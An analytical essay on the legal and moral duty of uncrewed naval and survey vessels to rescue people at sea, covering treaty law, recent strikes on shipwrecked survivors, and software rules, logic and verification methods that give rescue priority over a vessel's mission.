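Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2019), in *Naval robots and rescue*, argue that uncrewed craft could leave Article 18 in force but make it meaningless. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Navies have strong moral reasons to rescue people after a battle, including enemies.
2. The law requires them to do only what is possible.
3. An uncrewed craft is unlikely to be able to help unless its designers planned for it.
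4. If only such craft can reach the survivors in time, "all possible measures" may amount to none.
5. Shipwrecked people pose no military threat, so military necessity cannot justify making a navy's own sailors safer at their expense.
6. Designers should therefore give uncrewed craft above a certain size some ability to help.

They give four reasons for the opening premise. First, anyone who goes to sea may need rescue, and the burden of the practice is small compared with its benefit to the people it saves. Second, families need to know what happened to their relatives and to recover their bodies. Third, abandoning people and leaving them without hope is a separate wrong, even if a rescue would have failed. Fourth, sailors are enemies only because their countries are at war, and once they are out of the fight they are just people in need.

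The appeal to mutual benefit is weakest for a navy that sends only uncrewed craft to sea, where the problem is worst, because such a navy has few sailors who might need rescue in return. The other three reasons don't depend on reciprocity, and the last of them is enough to support the premise.

Sparrow and colleagues also worry about who makes the decisions. A captain who leaves people in the water knows he could end up there himself, but an engineer who designs a craft without life rafts works in an office and will probably never need one. They ask designers to imagine going to sea among the craft they build. They also ask States to establish quickly that such craft will be able to help with rescues, because the earliest designs will shape what everyone expects later, and they want designers to publicise these abilities.

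They suggest three abilities:

- recognising that there are probably survivors, and reporting their position to friendly, neutral or enemy forces;
- releasing life rafts, floats and supplies;
- taking people aboard, if necessary as prisoners of war.

They would expect aerial drones only to report people in distress. They thought taking people aboard was beyond the technology of the time and would suit only very large vessels. The Corsair has since shown that a small boat can carry people who cooperate, but enemy sailors might try to seize or sabotage it.

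### Replies to the argument

One objection to a duty to design uncrewed craft for rescue is that they are weapons, and no one expects a torpedo or a mine to rescue anybody. Sparrow and colleagues accept that this history counts against reading such a duty directly into Article 18. They answer that a torpedo destroys itself, while many uncrewed craft remain after an attack, and that until recently only a craft with people aboard could carry out a rescue. They also argue that a navy needs equipment that lets its people meet their duties, which doesn't require a machine to have duties of its own.

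A related reply is that what is "possible" depends on the craft used. This is largely correct as a reading of the treaty, because Article 18 governs what a navy does after a battle and does not expressly govern what it buys beforehand. But the duty belongs to the whole party, so a headquarters with a helicopter in range is not excused because its drone boat lacks a raft. The reply also does not answer the moral argument that a navy, like a commercial owner, should not be excused by its own choice of equipment.

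Submarines offer a better precedent for a limited duty. In 1942, Allied aircraft attacked a German U-boat that was rescuing survivors from the liner *Laconia*. Admiral Dönitz then ordered his crews to stop all such rescues and not to give survivors even food or water. Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* recounts that the Nuremberg tribunal found the order unlawful but did not count it towards his sentence, because British and American submarines had behaved in the same way. The US Commander's Handbook now requires submarines to search for survivors as far as military exigencies permit. If searching would create undue additional danger or prevent the submarine from completing its mission, the crew must pass on the survivors' position at the first opportunity.

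This precedent helps an uncrewed submarine, which also depends on staying hidden, but it does little for a drone boat on the surface. A submarine may have to transmit, and perhaps come closer to the surface, to report survivors. A drone boat's operator ashore can telephone a rescue coordination centre without the boat sending anything extra. The enemy may still learn from the call that a craft was nearby, but after a successful attack it will often know that already.

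A boat that stops to help is also an easy target. Button confirms that a warship remains a lawful target while it is recovering survivors. The Convention gives special protection to coastal rescue craft, but only if they do nothing else, which rules out an armed drone boat. An attack could also kill the survivors holding on to the boat. This danger is a good reason to wait until the fighting has stopped, or to release a raft and leave, but not a good reason to carry no raft. As in peacetime, danger is a weaker excuse for not helping when the boat has no crew.

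The last reply, that reporting a position is enough, was tested on 4 March 2026, when the submarine USS *Charlotte* torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. At least 87 people died, and Sri Lankan forces rescued 32. A US official said the United States had given Sri Lanka the ship's location, according to Associated Press' *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026). Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the agency that the United States should at least explain what else it could have done. Just Security's analysis found no breach even if the submarine had not called anyone, because the *Dena* had sent a distress call and rescuers arrived within an hour.

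That conclusion depends heavily on the distance to shore. If the frigate had sunk 300 nautical miles out, a ship travelling from shore at 20 knots would have taken 15 hours to reach the survivors. Many people without a raft might not have lived that long, even if the sinking had been reported immediately. Reporting is enough if rescuers can arrive in time, but otherwise the attacker needs to carry something it can leave for survivors, such as a raft.

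### One-way craft and craft that stay

Sparrow and colleagues accept that an explosive boat or drone that destroys itself on impact cannot help anyone afterwards. They think the case for rescue equipment is strongest for large craft that travel far and stay out for weeks, since these are most likely to be alone with survivors. The case is weaker for a boat that sailors control from a nearby ship, because the ship can help instead.

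| Craft | After the attack | What its navy can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One-way explosive boat or drone | Destroyed, along with its camera | Report the position of the attack; send another craft to look; appeal to neutral ships |
| Reusable armed aerial drone | Overhead until its fuel runs low | Count survivors, follow their drift and guide rescuers |
| Armed patrol boat without a crew | On the surface nearby | Follow survivors, release rafts and perhaps support a few people |
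| Large uncrewed warship | On the surface, with space aboard | All of these, and eventually carry survivors |

If only craft that survive an attack need rescue equipment, navies have an incentive to use craft that don't, to save money and trouble. Placing the duty on the party to the conflict reduces this problem. A navy that sends six explosive boats against a frigate will usually want to know whether the frigate sank, so it needs a drone, a satellite or some other means of watching. Anything that shows the damage may also show people in the water, giving the navy a position to report. Navies could reasonably assign an observer to this job when they plan one-way attacks on crewed ships.

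### The strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, the US military struck a boat in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs. Two men survived and clung to the wreckage. US forces fired again 41 minutes later and killed them, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*. Government sources told The Intercept (2025) that Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike.

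The US government maintains that the strike was lawful and says the country is in an armed conflict with "narco-terrorists". The White House said Bradley had acted within his authority and the law, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the "fog of war" and said he had not seen survivors in the water (This Was News, *News on December 02, 2025*, 2025). Bradley told lawmakers that Hegseth had given no order to kill survivors regardless of the circumstances (Barnes and Savage, *Video Complicates U.S. Boat Strike Explanation*, 2025). In August 2026 the Pentagon reported that its boat strikes had killed no civilians (Turse, *Total Whitewash*, 2026).

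In *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (Finley, 2025), legal experts say that attacking survivors would be a crime whether or not there was an armed conflict. Some reject the government's premise that there is a war, and argue that the killings therefore cannot be war crimes.

Even if the government is right about the conflict and the men's status, that doesn't settle what it owed them, because the protection of the shipwrecked covers fighters as well as civilians. Geoffrey Corn, a retired Army lawyer, said the law requires feasible rescue attempts even if suspected smugglers are combatants (Raw Story's *'Most troubling aspect'*). Article 18 applies to wars between States. ICRC's *Article 8* (1977), part of Additional Protocol II, sets out a very similar duty for other armed conflicts. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but it is bound by Article 3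 of the Second Geneva Convention, which also protects the shipwrecked in such conflicts.

It is harder to establish what the people watching could tell from the video. According to one account, the survivors were communicating with other cartel boats. Some members of Congress who watched it described two shirtless, unarmed men on capsized wreckage who had no radio and had waved their arms (Just Security). The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) reports that six people who saw the footage described the men as shipwrecked, helpless or clearly in distress.

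A remote viewer cannot ask a man waving from a wreck whether he is surrendering, asking for help or signalling to a friend. Under the ICRC's definition, the viewer doesn't need to know, because people in peril keep their protection unless they commit a hostile act. Even a radio call would not prove a hostile act, since shipwrecked people naturally call whoever might collect them. Hegseth's "fog of war" is a reason to keep watching, particularly when another strike cannot be undone and the men are stranded on wreckage.

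In those 41 minutes, someone could have called a rescue coordination centre, passed on the position and kept the camera on the men, all without a ship on the scene. Survivors are a foreseeable result of such attacks, so commanders can decide before they fire who will make that call. In June 2026, for example, a strike in the eastern Pacific killed two people and left six alive, according to Associated Press' *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026).

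## Writing a rescue rule that outranks the mission

Before a craft leaves port, its owners and commanders can arrange help for people in distress. They can also rule out help, sometimes without meaning to, through the instructions they load into the craft. The closest thing to a ban on ruling out help is SOLAS regulation V/34-1, which IMO adopted in the same 2004 resolution that widened the duty in V/33. Under V/34-1, the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" must not prevent or restrict the master from taking or executing a decision that the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea.

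Britain brought an earlier version into law through *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997). That version covered decisions necessary for safe navigation. Stopping for strangers does not make a ship's own navigation safer, so an owner could have argued that it did not protect such a stop.

### Decisions hidden in the mission file

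V/34-1 protects a person's judgement, but an uncrewed vessel's mission file can determine how the vessel responds before anyone has exercised judgement. The file holds the waypoints, speeds, boundaries and instructions that the operator loads before departure. Suppose the survey boat's file treats every floating object as an obstacle to pass at 200 metres, forbids the boat to leave the client's survey block, and does not require alerts about obstacles the boat has avoided. The boat steers round the dinghy and the master never hears of it. Because nobody gave an order, it appears that no decision was restricted.

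A lawyer could reply that V/34-1 covers "taking" a decision as well as executing it, and that hiding the dinghy from the master prevents the master from taking one. This is the better reading, but it is harder to enforce before a ship departs than to argue after someone has died.

Pressure from employers is an older problem. IGPI's *Guidance notes for videos*, published for shipowners' insurers, warns that some masters may be reluctant to use their authority for fear of repercussions, and suggests that managers ashore assure them of support. Marine Link describes a safety programme for towing vessels that requires each company's procedures to state that they do not limit the steps a master takes to assist vessels in distress. A mission file needs an equivalent that software can check. The boat should reject any file that switches off the rescue rule or hides detections from the master.

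### Putting a weight on rescue

Many robots choose what to do by adding up scores. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) steered small uncrewed boats this way in an exercise with simulated swimmers on a river. One behaviour gave high scores to headings and speeds that led to swimmers, another to those that obeyed the collision regulations, and a third to those that kept the boat inside an area of 100 by 60 metres. Each boat took the option with the highest weighted total. In every trial with eight boats, two to four left the area. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that the rescue behaviour "can overpower" the one that keeps boats in bounds, and suggest giving the boundary behaviour more weight.

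Rescue won that contest, but with other numbers the mission would win. Let *w* be the weight on a rescue, *q* the estimated chance that diverting will save someone, and *M* the cost of the diversion to the mission. The boat diverts only if *wq* > *M*, which means that *q* has to exceed *M*/*w*. With a weight of 1 million points:

| Mission | Cost of diverting, *M* | Chance of saving someone needed before the boat diverts |
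|---|---|---|
| Routine survey | 10,000 | 1% |
| Survey in a closing weather window | 600,000 | 60% |
| Military surveillance | 5 million | Never, because the chance can't exceed 100% |

The weight on rescue is the same in all three rows. Someone in sales or planning changed the outcome by entering a more valuable mission.

One answer is to calculate a weight for rescue large enough that it always outranks the mission. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a method by Rodriguez-Soto and others that finds the smallest weight at which the best plan for the combined score is also the best ethical plan. The guarantee holds for the situations used in the calculation. If the most valuable mission is worth 5 million points and the boat should act on a 5% chance that someone is in distress, the weight has to exceed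 100 million. A mission worth 10 million would break the guarantee. That weight would also make a boat on a routine survey divert for a 0.01% chance, so it would divert for nearly every bird and buoy.

A weight is also hard to inspect. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, point out that designers generally can't state in plain terms how a vehicle's behaviour will change if they reduce a weight. A flag State that approves a weight of 1 million therefore has little idea how it will affect the vessel's behaviour.

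### Putting rescue first

If rescue has strict priority over the mission, the software compares two plans on rescue alone and considers the mission only if they tie, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. The software therefore rejects the plan that is worse for rescue, however valuable its mission is.

Taken literally, a strict priority for rescue would stop all other work, because the boat could always slightly raise somebody's chances by searching instead of surveying. The rule therefore needs a definite event to trigger it.

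Dargasz's own design has triggers of this kind. A delivery robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge, and people sometimes fall into the river below. The robot learns two default rules, which apply unless a stronger reason defeats them, from corrections by a "moral judge". If someone is in the water, it should rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it should not push them off. It also learns from the corrections which rule takes priority when the two conflict. Until somebody corrects it, the robot delivers its package and ignores people who are drowning.

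That is a poor way to teach a duty that the treaties already state. Gonzalez and colleagues similarly argue that a robot doesn't need to discover norms that someone has already prescribed, such as the collision regulations. Dargasz's example also shows why the ranking has to cover more than rescue and mission. A robot that ranks rescue highest might push one person off the bridge to reach another, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. A survey boat should not run over one swimmer to reach another, so its rule should rank rescue above the mission but below the safety of everyone in the boat's path.

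### Vetoing bad actions

Some designers leave the planner alone and add a filter that blocks forbidden actions. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites an early example, Arkin's Ethical Governor, which blocked actions that broke prescribed rules. The boats on the river also had a filter, which allowed for the possibility that any other vessel might turn hard towards them at full speed and overrode the controls to keep them 13 metres away.

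A filter that only vetoes proposals can't start a rescue. Suppose the survey boat's planner proposes holding course, slowing down or passing the dinghy at 200 metres. None of these endangers anyone, so the filter allows all three. If the designer also forbids leaving the dinghy behind, the filter blocks every option that continues the survey, and the boat sits still without calling anybody. Something other than the filter has to propose sending an alert and going to help. A filter like the one on the river could also get in the way, because a boat that has to stay 13 metres from every other craft can't reach people in a sinking dinghy.

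Computer scientists separate safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A collision breaks a safety property at a definite moment, but a boat that has not yet gone to the dinghy can always go later, so no single moment proves that it has failed. Dargasz therefore uses a filter to enforce the ban on pushing people and trains the robot to carry out rescues as a separate task. With a time limit such as "within five minutes", anyone can see when the boat has broken its duty to rescue.

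### Asking a person, with a default

The last design sends the decision to a person and specifies what happens if no one answers. Ships already have bridge alarms, covered by the British guidance *MGN 610 MF Amendment 1*, that check whether the officer on watch is responding. If the officer does not respond, later stages sound for a backup officer or the master in their quarters, and for other crew. On some older equipment, the second stage may come up to 12 minutes 30 seconds after the first visual signal.

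That is too slow for an uncrewed boat that has just detected someone in the water. At 8 knots it would travel 3 km in that time, and a camera that can pick out a swimmer's head only within 100 metres would lose the swimmer in less than half a minute. The boat has to slow down and keep the person in view before anyone answers.

The boat's default when nobody answers matters more than how long it waits for a reply. If the default is to continue the mission, a dead telephone is enough to stop the boat from going to help. Going by default will sometimes waste time, but it is easier on a master who fears the employer, because the master only has to let an expensive diversion go ahead, not order it.

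A default that takes effect only when nobody has responded with a decision avoids the common objection that software should not overrule the people who answer for the ship. That objection is sound against software that locks the master out, which would be hard to reconcile with V/34-1. The MASS Code also provides for an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

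### The "Moral Rebel Agents" experiment

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested how software should choose between its assigned task and people it meets on the way. Their simulated rescue vehicle moved around a 20-by-20 grid containing five victims, and a user assigned it to rescue one of them. The vehicle could carry two people at once to a safe haven, and each victim could wait 45 units of time for pickup. The grid also had five randomly placed hazard zones, each 4 by 4 squares, and entering one broke a rule.

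They compared five programs, or "agents", on the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with a delay of five extra time units for each hazard square and once without. The agents that considered other victims used this score:

*U* = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The utilitarian agent turned aside for a nearby victim whenever the score after the pickup, *U*(*s′*), was higher than the present score, *U*(*s*). The utilitarian-deontic agent ("deontic" means concerned with duties) also required that the diversion be allowed, which here meant that the victim was outside the hazard zones:

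Allowed ∧ *U*(*s′*) > *U*(*s*)

The "dutiful" agent added a test of whether it could still save the assigned victim afterwards, and made at most one such diversion per mission:

Allowed ∧ CanStillSucceed ∧ *U*(*s′*) > *U*(*s*)

| Agent | Turns aside for others? | Avoids hazards? | Assigned victim saved, hazards cause delay | Assigned victim saved, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 72.6% | 100% |
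| Utilitarian | If the score rises | No | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | If allowed and the score rises | Yes | Far fewer than the deontic agent | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | If it can also still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also rescued the most people on average when hazards caused delay. The utilitarian-deontic agent rescued more than the utilitarian or the deontic agent, and the utilitarian agent rescued substantially more than the amoral one. Without the delay, the dutiful agent averaged 1.54 rescues per mission and the utilitarian-deontic agent averaged 1.36. The three agents that avoided hazards never entered one, with or without the delay.

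The scoring explains much of the poor record on assigned victims. It counts only what happens up to the moment of pickup, so a diversion of five clear squares gains 50 points and loses 5. The death of the assigned victim twenty steps later isn't counted. A weight can therefore fail even when it balances human lives against other human lives, if the software doesn't look far enough ahead.

The deontic agent's results also show that an absolute ban can prevent rescues. With no delay, the amoral agent saved every assigned victim, since no square is more than 38 steps from any other. The deontic agent lost 19% of them. Hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the grid, so most of the people it lost were probably inside one. A rescue rule for a vessel should excuse it only for serious danger.

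### When the assigned task is not a rescue

The dutiful agent's success depends on the kind of task it protects. Its assigned task was a rescue, so refusing a diversion meant keeping a promise to one person in danger, even though another might go without help. A survey boat built the same way would protect its survey. If its schedule had half an hour of slack, it would help the forty people in the dinghy only if the rescue fit within that time.

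The law puts rescue first when the task is cargo, surveying or surveillance, because V/33 does not make help depend on whether the mission can still succeed. The rule must therefore let the boat carry out a step of its mission only if it can still help without delay. Spending 40 minutes finishing a survey line would fail this test, but spending four minutes hauling in a towed sonar might pass, because a trailing cable could catch swimmers.

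If the survey boat finds a second group while heading to the first, the dutiful agent's caution makes sense again. The rescue coordination centre should then choose between the groups, since it may know of other ships.

### The rule in words

The following rule gives rescue strict priority over the mission, defines what triggers a rescue, and sets a default action for when the vessel gets no reply. The time limits suit a small, slow boat, and an operator should test other limits.

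1. **Detection.** When software detects what may be people in the water or in a small boat, the vessel slows down, keeps them in view and alerts the watchkeeper, who has two minutes to answer.
2. **Trigger.** The duty to act begins when a person confirms that people may be in distress, or when news of distress arrives from elsewhere and the vessel can help. It also begins if nobody answers and a closer look by the software still shows people.
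3. **Alert.** Within one minute of the trigger, the vessel sends its alert to the fixed minimum list of rescue centres and nearby ships. An alert that no person has checked is marked as such.
4. **Diversion.** Within five minutes of the trigger, the vessel heads for the people at the best safe speed. It then helps or stands by until release.
5. **Exceptions.** The master may decide not to go if the vessel is unable to, if going would cause serious danger, or if special circumstances make it unreasonable or unnecessary. Cost or delay to the mission is not enough.
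6. **Record.** A master who does not go logs a name, a time and a reason, and the rescue centre receives all three.
7. **Release.** The duty ends on the conditions in V/33, once the master has confirmed them.

To dismiss a detection, a watchkeeper must choose a reason such as "bird" or "buoy". The software keeps the video, and someone outside the project team reviews a sample of dismissals. Without these checks, a watchkeeper under pressure could dismiss an alert before the rescue rule took effect.

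Constant stopping is a practical concern, but the delay would be small on the long voyage in the earlier example. The detector raised about 52 alarms, so waiting the full two minutes at each would take an hour and three-quarters in total. Most checks would take only seconds.

### The rule in logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about time. G means "always", F≤*n* means "at some point within *n* minutes", and *p* W *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or for ever if *q* never does. For each encounter, let:

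- D = the trigger occurs
- A = the vessel has sent the alert to the full list
- H = the vessel is going to the people, helping them or standing by
- X = the master decides not to go, or to stop helping before release
- E = the reason is one of the permitted exceptions
- L = the master has logged the decision
- T = the rescue centre has received it
- R = release

The main parts of the rule are then:

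- G(D → F≤1 A)
- G(D → F≤5 (H W (X ∨ R)))
- G(X → (E ∧ L ∧ F≤1 T))

The formulas have no symbol for the mission, so the survey's value doesn't affect what they require. The mission could still affect the outcome through E, if a master calls a late survey a "special circumstance". Software can't reliably judge whether such a reason qualifies, so the rule sends it to people who can.

Formulas like these describe what the vessel does, not what somebody ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain why the difference matters. In ordinary temporal logic, anything that is always true is true now, so if "always" also meant "obligatory", every duty would be met automatically. A broken duty would then be a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows, including that the vessel may leave the dinghy without help.

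V/33 needs a logic that can handle broken duties, because it tells a master who does not go what to do next. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, can express both steps. Writing O(*a* / *b*) for "*a* is obligatory if *b*", they are:

- O(help / distress)
- O(log the reason and tell the rescue centre / distress and no help)

The temporal version does not preserve this ranking. A vessel that logged a plausible exception at every encounter would satisfy all three formulas without ever helping anyone, so only the master, not the software, should be able to make X true.

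A designer who uses a deontic logic still has to rank rescue above the mission. The logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopt derives obligations from a score for each possible future. If survey income dominates the score, the logic can produce a duty to keep surveying, so the score must first reflect the legal priority of rescue.

They also study how duties carry over. Someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, ought to go tomorrow. The rescue rule should work the same way. If a squall keeps the master from going, the end of the squall should trigger the rule again.

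### A survey boat ordered to continue

Suppose the dinghy with forty people appears half a nautical mile outside the client's survey block. The weather window closes that night, and the company wants the boat to stay on its line.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The camera detects the dinghy. The boat slows down and alerts the watchkeeper. |
| 14:01 | The watchkeeper confirms about forty people, low in the water. The duty to act begins. |
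| 14:02 | The alert has gone to the rescue centres and nearby ships. |
| 14:03 | A project manager orders the master to continue the survey. |
| 14:04 | The master opens the form for exceptions, finds no entry for a contract deadline and closes it. |
| 14:06 | Five minutes have passed with no exception in the log. The boat turns towards the dinghy. |
| 14:10 | The boat stands by, 150 metres downwind. |
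| 14:40 | The rescue centre requisitions a freighter an hour away. Its master is complying, and nobody has requisitioned the survey boat. |
| 15:40 | The freighter arrives. The survey boat, whose master chose to stay, goes back to work. |

The survey loses about an hour and three-quarters. A willing master would have sent the boat at 14:01, so the default is only a backstop. The master could also have accepted release at 14:40, though leaving forty people alone for an hour in a boat that might sink would have been a poor decision.

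In the 14:03 order, the manager tries to restrict a decision that V/34-1 protects. If the master had obeyed it, the software would have let the boat continue, but the rescue centre would have received the master's name and the reason within a minute, making it hard to break the rescue rule unnoticed.

The rescue rule should let the boat leave its survey block to reach people in distress, but not enter a minefield. Both boundaries are lines on a chart, so before departure the operator should mark each one in the mission file as a safety limit or a mission limit. The rule should let the boat cross only the mission limits.

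### The master's approval

The rule seems to conflict with the MASS Code if a flag State applies the Code to the boat. Under the Code, the navigation system should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan without the master's approval, which includes checking that the plan is correct. If conditions require a departure from the plan, the system should alert the master. On a strict reading, a boat whose master does not answer should stay on its survey line.

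The master can solve this by approving the diversion in advance, so that the boat is still following an approved plan when it diverts. The voyage plan would include a rescue branch that lets the boat go up to, say, 5 nautical miles from its planned route if the duty to act begins and the master does not respond, within stated limits on depth, weather and fuel. The branch would fit naturally in the rescue plan in chapter 21 of the Code, and the Code accepts that a navigation system may turn to avoid a collision.

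Nobody knows the destination in advance, so the master can check only the limits, and the system can check the route against the chart before the vessel turns. The Code does not mention this arrangement, so a flag State should confirm in writing that it accepts it.

Advance approval also makes V/34-1 more useful. When the master approves the branch before departure, the master is making a decision about safety of life. An owner who later deletes the branch from the mission file restricts that decision, and the deletion leaves a record.

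### When the link fails

Under the Code, a vessel that can no longer operate within its approved limits enters a fallback state, a predefined safe condition. Losing the link to the remote operations centre can trigger this. Many designers would have the boat stop, hold its position or return to a preset point. The fallback response should "avoid harm to human life", but a designer could read this as covering only harm that the boat causes. On that reading, a boat that loses its link beside the dinghy could leave it and return to the preset point.

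The Code allows more than one fallback state, so the operator should define another for open encounters. If the link fails while the boat is still some distance from the dinghy, the boat goes to its waiting position downwind, keeps the dinghy on camera, shows a light and plays its recorded messages. It repeats the alert by VHF radio, which does not need the satellite. As in any rescue, the motor stays off if people are close to the hull.

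A weak link is probably more common than a complete loss of connection. The Code provides for a scheme, fixed in advance, that ranks data so the most important gets through when capacity falls. If the satellite link dropped to 2,400 bits per second with 20 megabytes of survey data already waiting, a 300-character distress alert sent in order of arrival would wait more than 18 hours. At the front of the queue, it would take one second to send, and a small 50-kilobyte photograph would follow in just under three minutes.

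The Code leaves the ranking open, so the operator has to put distress alerts at the top. Elsewhere, the Code provides for software at the remote operations centre to help prioritise emergencies "occurring on board the MASS", so a ranking copied from that wording would leave out people in the water.

### False distress as a lure

Someone could pretend to be in distress to bring an uncrewed vessel close enough to steal, strip or sabotage. The Code provides for means to detect intruders, physical attacks and interference with the vessel's computers, but it does not deal with fake emergencies. Navies have the most reason to worry, since their boats may carry weapons or secret equipment.

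The rule has no exception for suspected traps, but it limits the risk in other ways. The alert goes out before the boat arrives, so a thief would be on camera and a rescue centre would already have the position. Standing by 150 metres away exposes the boat much less than going alongside. Even if one encounter in a hundred were a trap that cost the owner a $1 million boat, the average loss would be $10,000 per encounter. That risk justifies buying insurance, locking the controls and encrypting the data, but not leaving forty people in a dinghy.

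If the camera shows weapons, or the authorities have warned of traps in the area, the master may reasonably keep the boat further away and should log why. A general fear of traps should not justify keeping away, because any dinghy could be one.

A false release may be more dangerous than a false alarm. Anyone with a VHF radio can announce that the rescue is over, and a boat that acted on the message would leave. The operator should call the rescue centre back on a known number before accepting a release by radio.

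### Leaving the diversion to a person

A more cautious proposal is for the machine to always raise the alarm and for a named human to decide whether to divert. The treaties place the duty on a master, and the Code provides for the master to approve changes to the plan. A person can also weigh things the software may miss, such as a helicopter overhead or a rescue centre's request to stay away. Most importantly, a court would know whom to question about the decision.

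In most encounters a person answers the alarm within minutes, so the rule and the narrower proposal would produce the same result. They differ only when nobody answers in time. Suppose that happens with 5% of alarms, because the link is down or one watchkeeper is looking after eight boats. With the detector from the earlier example, that is 2.6 unanswered alarms per voyage. If a closer look takes ten minutes each time, the boat loses 26 minutes per voyage.

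Over a hundred such voyages, the closer looks would take about 43 hours, or roughly five hours of surveying time per person, and confirm eight or nine people whose alarms had gone unanswered. If the closer look wrongly confirmed 2% of other objects, the rescue centres would also receive about five false alerts. Under the narrower proposal, the boat would send an alert for those eight or nine people but leave them behind. It might not even send the alert if "always" meant "after a watchkeeper has confirmed".

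The default is worth having for a small boat in open water. It is harder to justify for a 200-metre cargo ship in a busy traffic lane, where an unsupervised turn could cause a collision and put more people in the water. A ship like that should raise the alarm, slow down if it can do so safely, and call one named person after another until somebody makes the decision. If its calls regularly go unanswered, the flag State should require more watchkeepers before it lets the ship sail.

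## Testing and certifying rescue behaviour

A company that builds the rescue rule into its survey boat may claim that the boat will help people in distress. No single test can prove this claim, because it combines six smaller ones.

| Claim | Most useful evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The boat sees people | Sea trials with dummies and small boats | Seas, light and distances that nobody tried |
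| It classifies distress correctly | Comparison with experienced rescue coordinators | Mistakes that the coordinators share |
| It decides according to the rule | Model checking, a form of computer proof | Whether the boat's information is true |
| It alerts in time | Timed trials over the real radio and satellite links | Whether anyone acts on the alert |
| It acts safely near people | Simulation, then sea trials | How frightened people will behave |
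| Its operator cannot quietly switch this off | Tests against a contrary mission, and sealed records | Methods the tester did not think of |

Suppose the boat detects 95% of the people it meets, classifies 95% of those cases correctly, always decides correctly, alerts in time in 99% of cases and acts safely in 90%. If the failures are independent, it does everything right for about 80% of those people. A company that advertised only its perfect decision score would mislead its customers, even though the score is accurate.

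Judgements of distress are the hardest to score, because someone has to supply the right answers. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choices in dilemmas with those of an ethicist. A tester could similarly compare software's judgements of recorded sightings with those of rescue coordinators. But Frontex's staff judged the *Adriana* not to be in distress, so software that copied them would have passed such a test and left the boat alone. The test set should therefore include boats whose fate is known, both those that sank and those that arrived.

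### Proving what the boat decides

Model checking examines every situation a program can reach to find any that breaks a stated rule. It suits the decision layer, the part of the software that selects the vessel's actions based on sensor data.

Take a very small decision layer that runs the first line that applies, again and again:

1. If a survey line is unfinished, follow it.
2. If the boat believes people are in distress and has not sent an alert, send one.
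3. Otherwise, wait.

The rule to check is that a belief in distress always leads to an alert, or G(D → F A) in the notation of the rescue rule, with F meaning "eventually". Three yes-or-no facts matter, which gives eight combinations. The checker starts with an unfinished line, no distress and no alert. At each step it lets the camera report distress or not, and lets the client add survey lines or not. It reaches six combinations:

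| Believes people are in distress | Line unfinished | Alert sent | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | Follows the line |
| No | No | No | Waits |
| Yes | Yes | No | Follows the line |
| Yes | No | No | Sends the alert |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Follows the line |
| Yes | No | Yes | Waits |

(The other two have an alert without a belief in distress. They cannot occur, because the boat in this example alerts only when it believes in distress and never drops the belief.)

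The checker then searches for a case in which the boat never sends the alert, and finds one in the third row. If the client keeps adding lines, the boat keeps following them instead of sending the alert. An ordinary test with one short line would have missed this, because the boat would have sent the alert after finishing the line.

The programmer swaps the first two lines and runs the checker again. Now every combination with distress and no alert leads to an alert at the next step, so the rule holds however the facts change. If each step takes less than a minute, the program also meets the one-minute limit. A real decision layer is much harder to check, since 30 yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations.

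The proof does not show that the belief is true. A boat with its cameras switched off never believes anyone is in distress, so it satisfies the formula. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, deliberately accept this limit. They feed the decision layer every combination of inputs and check its choices, leaving the sensors and controls to other methods. In one of their examples, if a robot searching collapsed buildings believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually believe the person is free or intend to free them. A robot that always intended to help but never did would pass, so the rescue rule refers to alerts sent and courses steered.

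Checking a model of the software can also miss errors in the code if the two differ. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) avoids this problem by checking the program itself, on a modified virtual machine that can explore every path the program might take. Dennis and colleagues describe this as typically much slower than checking a model.

### Checking the rule itself

A program can follow a bad rule perfectly. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes ETHAN, an agent that ranks plans by the ethical principles they break. Model checking showed that ETHAN chose a plan that broke a principle only when its ranking made every other option worse. If an owner ranked a late survey as worse than leaving people behind, ETHAN would sail on and still pass the same check.

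Logic can help expose a bad rule before anyone builds it into a boat. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of an industry rulebook for self-driving cars into deontic logic and found that the rules let a car facilitate an accident. A flag State could test the rescue rule the same way, for example by checking whether any combination of exceptions lets the boat leave people in distress when no named person has decided that it should.

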